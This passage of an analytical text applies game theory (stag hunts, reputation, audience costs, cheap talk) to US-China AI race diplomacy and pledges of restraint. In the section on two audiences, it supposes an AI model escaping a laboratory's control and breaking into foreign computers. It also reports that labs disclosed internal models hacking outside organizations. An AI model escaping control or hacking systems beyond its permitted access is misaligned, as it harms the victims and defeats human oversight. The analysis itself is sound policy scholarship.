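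States can send different messages even though every state wants its rival to hold back, as Aumann assumed, because they differ in how much they care about knowing what the rival will do, as opposed to influencing it. A normal state loses out whenever it meets a very tough one, which arms while the normal state holds back. Baliga and Sjöström show that any pattern of talk that keeps an arms race from being certain must leave peaceful states exposed in this way.

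It is harder to say whether governments behave like this. Baliga and Sjöström offer some historical parallels. Hitler, an insincere dove, signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before concluding successful arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the types, but they don't show that anyone read the messages as the model requires. Both governments would have to understand that hostile announcements from both sides are a reason to relax. Without that shared understanding, they could ignore each other's messages, which is also an equilibrium.

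### How much trust is enough

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He defines trust as the probability that another state gives to its being trustworthy. Cooperation requires a minimum level of trust, which depends on the payoffs. With Aumann's payoffs, that minimum is 7/8 if trustworthy states refrain from arming.

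In an earlier version of Kydd's theory, from 1997, states are either greedy or security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström note that a few greedy states can't start a spiral there, because security seekers have no reason to arm when greedy states are rare enough, say 1 in 100. Two security seekers may still both arm out of habit or confusion, but then they only need to settle on the better of two stable outcomes, which a pledge can help them do.

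If trust is below the minimum, at 70% for example, two sincere states will both arm whatever they promise, unless they can send costly signals. Simply spending money won't work. In Aumann's game, gaining its rival's trust is worth 2 to a trustworthy state (9 instead of 7), but it is worth 3 to an untrustworthy state that gets 10 by arming alone, so the untrustworthy state would spend more. The signal has to cost the untrustworthy state more than the trustworthy one. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack might cost a trustworthy state 1 and an untrustworthy one 4, in which case only the trustworthy state would do it. One of Kydd's main examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

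### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Suppose a state that arms alone gets 10 instead of 8 in Aumann's table. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and neither state has a reason to hold back, even if it believes the other's promise to do so. Much of the dispute over AI racing is about the size of this payoff, which is what a country would gain by going ahead while its rival held back.

Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) generally think a country would gain a lot by racing alone. They argue that if the United States stops, China will take the lead. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that this argument undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would threaten the country that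 built it. They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

That figure depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% confident in China's restraint. A vague assurance might be enough in the earlier example, but almost nothing would be in this one, even though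 the countries in both may prefer that nobody race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, let the type of game depend on how bad the two governments think it would be to lose control of AI. Each government either races or pauses. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which would harm both countries. They measure this harm relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology.

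| Cost of losing control | Best response if the rival pauses | Best response if the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | No level is enough |
| 2 | Pause | Race | 79% |
| 4 | Pause | Race | 31% |
| 9 | Pause | Pause | None |

As with the training pledge in the last chapter, talk is useless in the top row and unnecessary in the bottom row. It can help when the cost is between about 1.6 and 8.9, where the game is a stag hunt, though it is needed less as the cost rises. The range also depends on the prize. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the stag hunt would begin at a cost of about 0.8. When one country is far behind, there can also be a case where the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, and a pledge from the laggard would then be worth little.

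Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. They accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present. Their model assumes that both governments know the cost and agree on it. This leaves out a difficulty from the last chapter, that a government can't easily convince its rival that it really fears the technology.

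Leaders' statements about the prize suggest the opposite. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is close to the winner-takes-all assumption. They themselves think that a race would risk defeat, war and loss of control, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so they advise Washington not to provoke China. That advice makes most sense in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma China would race whether or not anyone provoked it.

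Studies published by RAND, an American research organization, differ in emphasis. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reflects the pessimistic reading, but Roussel and colleagues credit their model with bridging the two views by accounting for states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

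In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps places the prisoner's dilemma in transparency instead. A state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own may put itself at a disadvantage. If she is right, two governments could be in a stag hunt over building the most powerful systems but in a prisoner's dilemma over disclosing their progress. Each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but neither would want to provide the evidence needed for that trust. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect the data centers for such a project to be easy to observe from outside, and they argue that even very imperfect checks could be enough because both sides have so much to lose from a race.

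## Reputation for honesty and the costs other states impose

The models in the last chapter treat an arms race as a single round. But governments deal with each other for decades, and a government that lies to a rival about its plans may later need that rival to believe it. The political scientist Anne Sartori built a theory of diplomacy on this idea in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and expanded it in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005).

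Sartori models a state that faces a series of disputes, and only the state knows which ones it would fight over. It can tell an opponent that it will fight, but if it is caught bluffing, others stop believing its threats for a time. It must then either fight for things it could have gotten through diplomacy or give them up. In this model, states therefore use diplomacy honestly most of the time, even though their statements are costless.

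An honest state has to give way in some disputes that it could have won with a bluff. Sartori calls this a "trade" of issues over time, in which states tend to get their way on what matters most to them and concede the rest. She argues that a state can make its threats more credible by admitting that a small issue isn't worth a war, whereas traditional deterrence theory advised states to fight over small issues to show that they would fight over large ones.

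The states in Sartori's model differ only in their circumstances, so a reputation of this kind is not an estimate of a state's type. A state with a clean record still has something to lose by lying, so a rival that thinks any government would cheat if it gained by doing so can still trust one that would lose more than it gained. A government can protect its record by refusing to promise what it doesn't intend to do, and it then has more to lose from its first lie.

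### When a lie pays

Let v be what a state gains each year from being believed, g its one-time gain from a lie, and δ (delta) the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. A δ of 0.9 means that a benefit worth 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. If other states would never again believe a liar, a lie costs the state v in every later year. In today's terms, that loss is

L = δv + δ²v + δ³v + …

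Multiplying L by δ gives the same series without its first term, so L − δL = δv, and L = δv/(1 − δ). The state does best to be honest as long as

δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the loss is 9, so a state gains from lying once g exceeds 9. In Sartori's theory the punishment is temporary, so the loss is smaller, about 3.7 if other states disbelieve the liar for five years. The condition also assumes that other states discover the lie, which is less certain with a promise of restraint than with a threat. The babbling equilibrium is still possible, because if a state expects nobody to believe it, its v is zero and it has no reason to be honest.

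### The leader's word and the country's

Sartori's model does not include changes of leader. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) compares what happens when a reputation for honesty belongs to the country with what happens when it belongs to the individual leader. If it belongs to the country, other states will distrust the next president as much as the one who lied, so replacing the president does not restore the country's credibility. If it belongs to the leader, a successor starts with a clean record. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, even if they approved of the bluff, because doing so restores the country's credibility.

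Suppose a country would gain 10 from a lie and lose 9 from the damage to its reputation for honesty. If the reputation belonged to the country, a leader who cared only about the country would lie. If it belonged to the leader, and voters were sure to remove a liar, the leader would also have to weigh the loss of office. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. Other states can strengthen a leader's incentive to be honest. An essay published by the Hoover Institution argues that states must openly declare when a threat is aimed at a leader and not the country, because citizens otherwise have less reason to depose the leader.

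This arrangement suits threats better than promises. A crisis usually ends while the leader who made the threat is still in office, but a pledge of restraint may have to last for decades. If every new leader starts with a clean record, a new leader can drop a predecessor's promise without damaging their own reputation for honesty.

Beijing does not accept that American promises expire in this way. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026) reported that he was likely to invoke a 1982 joint statement, possibly at the US National Archives. In it, Ronald Reagan's government said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. The sales have continued under the six presidents since Reagan. Washington has long maintained that the reduction depended on China's peaceful conduct towards Taiwan. Beijing considers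 the promise broken, but has continued to sign statements with American presidents.

### Do governments judge each other by the past?

Jonathan Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that leaders tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character, and conduct they welcome by its circumstances. When an opponent backs down, they assume it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time, so the opponent does not get a reputation for weakness.

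Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which covers the crises of the 1930s, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. He found that leaders judged a threat by the opponent's present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether the opponent had kept its word before. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials did not discount his later threats. This is a problem for Sartori's theory, which implies that they should have.

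Anecdotes conflict on whether a state that backs down once loses credibility in later crises. Saddam Hussein told others that the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some marines were killed, and War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* argues that later American withdrawals reinforced his belief that Washington would not risk heavy casualties to remove him. War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) quotes the Russian editor Fyodor Lukyanov, who dismissed the idea that President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had encouraged Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine. Lukyanov, unlike Saddam, was describing someone else's reasoning, but neither anecdote can settle the question.

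Statistical studies have found more evidence that reputation matters than these case studies did. Countries that backed down in earlier disputes are more likely to face new ones, even after a change of leader, though the effect may not carry over well from one kind of issue to another. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Mercer and Press studied crises that had already begun. A state whose reputation deters challengers has fewer crises, so a study of crises would mostly miss that benefit.

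Sartori's later work suggests another reason for the mixed results. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) shows that challengers learn little from a state's past when its willingness to fight is very likely to change from one dispute to the next. But a moderate chance of change gives a state more reason to build a reputation, because it may need one later, when it is less willing to fight.

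Most of this research concerns a reputation for resolve, but a government that breaks a promise of restraint doesn't look weak. Mercer's psychological argument implies that a rival would take a breach as proof of bad character but would attribute years of compliance to circumstances, such as a shortage of chips. Compliance would then do little to build the state's reputation for honesty.

### Who would punish a broken pledge

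An *international audience cost* is the penalty that other states impose on a state for acting against its own public commitment. The simplest penalty is to stop believing that state, which takes no organization and little effort. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, notes that direct sanctions for breaking international law are rare, and that rationalist scholars usually treat exclusion from future treaties as the penalty for a violation. If that were the only penalty, the law might seem powerless in security matters, where the stakes are high. Blandford also considers how a violation can serve as a focal point, a conspicuous event around which other states come to see the violator as a threat. A restraint pledge has no legal force, so a breach would probably be less conspicuous.

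Stronger penalties, such as sanctions, also cost the states that impose them. Suppose that ten states would each gain 1 if someone punished a liar, and that any one of them could do so at a cost of 3. Together they would gain 10, but the state that acted would lose 2 overall, so each would rather leave the punishment to another. These states may also not have received a promise themselves, or may disagree about whether anyone broke one.

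Third states may also depend on the state that breaks its pledge. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that new American rules issued in November 2026 require a license to ship top AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A government that needs Washington's permission to equip its data centers has a strong reason to overlook a broken American promise about AI.

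### The Geneva truce

The injured party has the most reason to act, but it also has a reason to forgive. On 12 May 2025, the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in Geneva. It began to fray almost immediately because they disagreed about what each had pledged, according to *London Calling*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The Americans believed that China had agreed to lift its export controls on seven rare earth elements. China held that the controls addressed military uses of the minerals and were compatible with the agreement. China also objected to new American guidance restricting chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

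A Chinese spokesperson accused Washington of having "violated" the agreement, citing the chip guidance, a halt to sales of chip design software and the revocation of student visas (Axios, *China accuses U.S. of violating trade truce, vows "forceful measures"*, 2025). Trump had already posted that China "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US" (Fortune, 2025). The American restrictions on software and visas were part of a response to China's rare earth controls, so each side took the other's punishment as evidence of bad faith.

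On 26 June, 45 days after Geneva, the two governments announced a new deal. China would speed up export licenses for rare earths, and the United States would reverse its latest export controls and keep admitting Chinese students. If a country's credibility is worth 1 unit a year, losing it for 45 days takes away only about 0.12 units, so the penalty that mattered was the retaliation.

Similar disputes followed in October 2025, when MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, complained that Washington had introduced several restrictions within 20 days of talks in Madrid. These included the Affiliates Rule, which extended export controls to thousands of Chinese companies. After further talks in Kuala Lumpur, MOFCOM announced that the United States would suspend the rule for a year. In November 2026 the ministry said that new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad departed from the consensus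 between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Two days later Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

These episodes count against any simple version of Sartori's theory, because neither government lost its ability to make agreements. But the London deal was an exchange of licenses for the removal of controls, which each side could check for itself. CSIS also warned that both sides might be learning to hold on to every source of leverage, as one would expect of governments that had stopped relying on each other's word. Because the Geneva terms were open to dispute, neither government had to admit that it had lied.

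### The condition applied to AI pledges

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches easily passes the test because a government would gain almost nothing by breaking it. A costless training pledge was worthless in the version where a lead is valuable and the game is played once. If the game repeats every year, a state that breaks the pledge gains 1 now (8 instead of 7) but loses 1 in every later year (6 instead of 7), because its rival responds by training too. The state then does at least as well by keeping the pledge whenever δ is at least one half.

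The result depends on the lead being temporary. If training alone were worth 17 in the year of the breach, g would be 10, and even a state with a δ of 0.9 would cheat. It would be even more tempted if the lead made it strong enough to ignore its reputation, because v would then disappear.

The other two terms can also change a lot. In each row of this table, v starts at 1 and δ at 0.9, and any breach ends trust permanently.

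| Circumstances | Largest gain that reputation can outweigh |
|---|---|
| No complications | 9 |
| Each year there is a 25% chance that the leader will leave office, and the leader doesn't care what happens afterwards | 2.1 |
| Each year there is a 30% chance that one side will win the AI race, after which nobody's word matters | 1.7 |
| A breach also ends other cooperation worth 2 a year | 27 |

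A change of government can also change whose reputation is at stake. Biden made the Lima pledge, and if reputations belong to leaders, Trump could have abandoned it without damaging his own. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military operations would put Trump's reputation at stake too, but the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention it, so other states would find it hard to accuse Xi of breaking it. Xi, unlike either American president, took part in both meetings. Later research suggests that reputations attach to countries as well as leaders, in which case a new president who broke an old pledge would suffer some, but not all, of the damage to reputation.

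The last row of the table gives the most hopeful figure. Washington and Beijing have been giving themselves more to lose. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and they have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The number of states watching also matters. *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts* argues that a state facing several rivals has more reason to invest in its reputation if it has failed in past disputes.

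But other cooperation protects an AI pledge only if a breach would put that cooperation at risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen agreement, according to AsiaOne. Keeping the two apart stops a quarrel over chips from destroying a promise about weapons, but a government might then break the promise without losing any trade. The more two governments gain from working together, the more a liar stands to lose, but its victim also stands to lose more by punishing it, as the Geneva truce illustrates.

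## Private assurances, public declarations and several audiences at once

Other states can punish a government for breaking its word only if they know what it promised. A government that wants to reassure a rival must therefore decide who else should hear the promise. It can announce its restraint at a summit or send an envoy to tell the rival's leader privately. Scholars of diplomacy disagree about which is more convincing, and most of them were writing about threats rather than reassurances.

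### The case for speaking in public

The usual argument for making a pledge public is that the leader then has more to lose by breaking it. Voters, legislators and allies learn of the pledge and can punish the leader for breaking it, while the recipient of a private pledge can do little more than stop believing the sender. In the first chapter's example of a binding pledge, an aggressive state stood to gain 5 by exploiting its rival and to lose 6 for breaking its word, so it kept its word. Suppose the rival imposes only 2 of that 6 and other audiences impose the rest. If the state makes the same pledge in private, it cheats because it would lose only 2 and still gain 5.

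The same calculation applies to assurances as to threats, and there is some evidence that breaking an assurance carries a penalty. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, a survey experiment, gave Americans a hypothetical scenario in which China and Japan build up their forces. Breaking a commitment to peace made a country's later commitments less credible to respondents, especially if the country was a rival.

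Leaders have less reason to publicize an assurance than a threat, however. In Kydd and McManus's model (*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, 2017), threats are useful in most negotiations because they can win a state a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. A leader may therefore threaten publicly even when there is little danger of war, but promising restraint then would gain little and let opponents at home complain of weakness.

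### What secrecy can do

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) concludes that private threats can be useful, even though voters can't punish a leader for backing down from a threat they don't know about. In its model, the threatened country has a domestic audience too, and its leader finds it harder to give way when the whole country is watching.

Suppose this leader would lose 4 by giving way, plus another 5 if the public knows about the threat, and would lose 10 in a war. If the threat is public and the sender is certain to carry it out, the leader loses 10 by refusing and 9 by giving way, and so gives way. If the threat is private and there is only an even chance that the sender means it, the leader loses 5 on average by refusing and 4 by giving way, and so still gives way, even though the threat is half as credible.

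Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada. Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would send troops to mark the boundary if arbitration failed. In 1903 an arbitration tribunal settled the dispute, largely in America's favor.

The recipient of an assurance can also look weak, since a leader who slows an AI program because of a rival's promise will face accusations of naivety. In the first chapter, the country that feared its competitor would itself wait if it was at least 60% sure that the competitor would show restraint. If waiting after a public pledge also lowered its leader's payoff by 1 at home, the leader would need to be 70% sure. A private assurance would not have to be quite as convincing.

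But secrecy helps less with assurances than it did over Alaska. Kurizaki's leader has to choose between two bad outcomes, and secrecy makes one of them less bad. A leader who receives an assurance mainly doubts that it is true. Secrecy does nothing to remove that doubt, and may add to it, because fewer people could punish a lie.

*Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) argues that giving assurances in secret can create a penalty of its own. On this account, leaders reassure an enemy in secret when they face strong opposition at home, and the enemy can then hurt them by revealing what they said. The talks may also leak by accident.

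Suppose a leader loses 10 if a private assurance is exposed. A sincere leader gains 4 from better relations and runs a 20% risk of a leak, so the assurance is worth 2 on average. A deceiver gains 7 from the rival's false sense of security, but the rival eventually discovers the deception and publishes the assurance, so the deceiver loses 3 overall. Only the sincere leader therefore sends the assurance. If the leader had no serious opponents and lost only 1 from exposure, a deceiver would gain 6 and send it too, so the rival could learn nothing from it.

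Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to Chinese leaders in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo accord in 1993. Politicians take the danger of exposure seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A few days later he handed back a letter from Khrushchev that recorded the understanding.

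The theory implies that a secret assurance is most believable when the leader's own supporters would hate it. No American president would lose many votes for telling Xi privately that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so Xi could not have hurt Biden much by revealing a secret version of the Lima statement. A president who had promised voters victory in the AI race would risk much more by secretly promising to slow down.

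If a secret promise is exposed, supporters punish the leader for making it, not for breaking it. A leader who has broken one can tell angry supporters that it was a trick on the enemy. So accepting the risk of exposure may show that a leader is sincere when making the promise, but it may do little to hold the leader to it later, and it does not bind a successor at all. Nixon told the Chinese that he meant to establish full diplomatic relations in his second term. He resigned in 1974, and the two countries did not establish them until 1979.

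### What American officials noticed in the Berlin crisis

Between 1958 and 1963 the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) uses this crisis to test whether American officials paid most attention to Soviet leaders' actions, their public statements or their private ones. It draws on more than 18,000 declassified documents: 3,977 State Department telegrams, which mostly reported private conversations, 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press statements, and 3,726 White House papers.

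They split these into passages of 300 words and read about 1,900 of them. In the telegrams and broadcasts, they looked for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin. In the White House papers, they looked for signs that officials thought it was. They then trained a statistical model on these judgments and used it to classify the remaining passages by the words in them. For actions, they went through 1,601 *New York Times* articles and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, the Soviets or East Germans held up military convoys and transports. The others included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

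The table shows how much the number of White House documents expressing concern rose with one more signal of each kind. It counts only statements by senior Soviet officials.

| One more | Immediate effect | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Private threat | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking of signals stayed the same when Katagiri and Min allowed for elections, other Soviet-American disputes and the change of president in 1961. Theories of costly signaling usually rank public statements at or near the top and private ones at the bottom.

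Katagiri and Min argue that Soviet public statements were a weaker signal than private ones because they were noisier. There were far more of them and they had to serve several audiences, so they varied more in how threatening they were, even in the tensest months of 1961. Kennedy made a similar point to Khrushchev that October, writing that their private letters could be "free from the polemics" of the cold war.

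Actions can be just as hard to interpret when they have more than one audience. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon's administration put American forces around the world on alert to impress Moscow, and the press reported it the next day. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The Berlin study by Katagiri and Min measures what White House officials wrote about, which may differ from what they believed. Telegrams reporting private threats went straight to these officials, who may have passed them on without being convinced. The study covers threats, but promises of restraint can get lost in a stream of propaganda just as easily, so a private promise should at least get more attention, though it may not deserve belief. On 18 October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy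 in the White House that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, when Kennedy had already seen photographs of the missiles there.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (Takei 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to measure how much each one matters. The 1,203 American respondents judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats made them think it more likely, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. The results suggested that respondents expected voters to punish a leader who backed down.

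The two studies may be compatible. Takei's respondents read a short description in which the threat was obvious, whereas Kennedy's staff had to find one among thousands of pages. Publicity may make a message slightly more credible to readers who notice it, but also make them less likely to notice it.

### When a second listener makes the speaker honest

A second audience can also change whether a government wants to tell the truth, even if nobody punishes a lie. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who do not. Each listener wants to respond correctly, and the speaker cares about both responses.

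A speaker can be honest with a listener in private if, whichever of two possibilities is true, the speaker does at least as well when that listener believes the truth as when the listener believes the opposite. In public, the speaker has to tell both listeners the same thing, so a loss from one believing the truth can be offset by a gain from the other, as long as the total is not negative in either case.

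Suppose a government knows whether it will hold back on AI or race, and it speaks to both its rival and a home audience of companies and voters who want their country to win.

| Gain from being believed truthfully | Government that will hold back | Government that will race |
|---|---|---|
| By the rival | +3 | −2 |
| By the home audience | −1 | +4 |
| By both, in public | **+2** | **+2** |

A government would privately promise its rival to hold back whether it meant to race or not, so the promise conveys nothing. It would also privately promise its home audience to race, whatever its intentions, because voters and companies support a government that they think is trying to win. But a government that means to race needs companies to build data centers and legislators to pay for them, so it would lose more by misleading them than it would gain by misleading the rival. When both audiences are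 listening, a government does best to tell the truth, whether it means to race or hold back. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, because neither audience could get an honest answer alone.

A public pledge of restraint is more informative when the home audience wants a race, because the pledge then disappoints people whose help a racing government would need. If voters and companies wanted restraint, a racing government would have a reason to lie to them as well, and its public promise would be no more informative than its private one. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) makes the related argument that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because keeping up a false one while planning something hostile is costly.

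A second listener can also prevent honest communication, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Suppose an AI model escapes a laboratory's control and breaks into computers abroad. The government wants its rival to know how serious this is, because the rival might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But the government may not want to admit a serious incident to its own public. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organizations, several state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI and members of Congress demanded hearings, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

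| Gain from being believed truthfully | Serious incident | Minor incident |
|---|---|---|
| By the rival | +2 | +2 |
| By the home audience | −5 | +1 |
| By both, in public | **−3** | **+3** |

The government reports both kinds of incident accurately in private but calls every incident minor in public, so the rival learns nothing from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons suspected that summits have the same problem. They wrote that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, there might be nothing left but "vacuous posturing".

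Most private channels can leak, and in the two examples a higher chance of a leak should make a rival trust incident reports less and promises of restraint more. A government that reports a serious incident gains 2 if the rival knows the truth but loses 5 if the report gets out, so it will report honestly only if the chance of a leak is at most 40%. A racing government that falsely promises restraint gains 2 from the rival but loses 4 if its own companies hear the promise and believe it, so it will lie unless the chance of a leak is at least 50%.

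In the first example, the government may also prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two employees competing for one promotion. If both will stay in the hope of getting it, the boss has good reason not to say who is ahead. Similarly, suppose that without any announcement the rival would hold back and the home audience would assume that the government was racing. A government that will hold back then gets 3 by staying vague instead of 2 by being honest, and one that will race gets 4 instead of 2. Both stay vague, although an honest public declaration was possible. If the rival were going to arm unless reassured, a government that meant to hold back would get nothing by staying vague, so it would declare its intention. Clear public pledges should therefore be more common when the rival is visibly alarmed.

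Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found in the laboratory that adding a second audience changed what a sender told the first. Its players had known payoffs and at most two listeners, while a government speaking about AI has many more. Allies may wonder whether it will still be strong enough to defend them, officers may change what they plan to buy, and companies may decide whether to order chips for a training run that the pledge would forbid. A government can tell its rival that it will hold back and its voters that it will win, but the rival will hear both. The rival should give more weight to what the government tells the audience it would be most harmed by misleading. For a training pledge, that audience is probably the companies, which need to know early whether to build.

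### The Washington summit of September 2026

The two governments again published separate accounts of Xi's three-day visit to Washington in late September 2026. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet did not define an incident. The fact sheet also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

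China's Foreign Ministry published a single page with few details. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two sides would set up a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. Some Chinese-language media have also distanced themselves from the American term "superintelligence". In November the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix put the term in quotation marks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report on Bessent's plans for the talks, and referred to the dangers simply as "AI risks".

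The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording. But many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist. If a Chinese model caused a serious but ordinary computer failure, Beijing could say that the failure was not an "SI incident" and that it had no duty to report it. Ambiguous terms let each side accuse the other of bad faith, as happened with the Geneva trade truce.

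The two texts did not conflict on restraint, because neither committed its government to any. Neither leader therefore had to reassure a rival at the expense of his own supporters. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

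Bessent, who negotiated the channel, had been blunter on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that an optimist could take this to mean that Chinese cooperation would change the American position. A pessimist would expect Washington to go ahead either way. A government in a stag hunt and one in a prisoner's dilemma could both say what Bessent said, so Beijing could not tell from his words which game Washington was playing.

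Chinese statements were also mixed. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". But before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that attacked Anthropic and set two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. Washington would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition and prove that any rules applied equally to American companies. The demand for equal rules may have been sincere, but it would also have suited a government that wanted to avoid new limits and blame the United States.

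On 10 November Bessent spoke to both audiences at a New York dinner that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, attended. He said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said that their interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. Xie called for cooperation and careful management of differences. Each man could have given his speech to a purely domestic audience without much embarrassment, which suggests that neither speech told the other government much about restraint.

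The incident channel is more promising because it resembles the second example above, in which a private listener gets the truth and a public one does not. Its main weakness is the missing definition of a reportable incident. Without one, a government that receives no warning can't tell whether nothing has happened or the other side considered an incident too minor to mention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

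It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and The Straits Times had reported that the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that week would advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI there, but the agreement on military operations that Bessent described afterwards is different from a session in which officials compare how they test models. An unannounced session would not be a bad sign in itself, because officials may describe their own failures more frankly when nobody at home is listening. But it would give allies and voters nothing to hold either government to.

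## Tying hands and sinking costs: Fearon's distinction

A public pledge ties a leader's hands, because voters and allies can punish a breach. A leader can also sink costs by paying up front for an action such as mobilizing troops. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares the two signals in a model of threats, so it is easiest to explain the theory with a threat first and then consider how it applies to a promise.

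### Who moves, and who pays when

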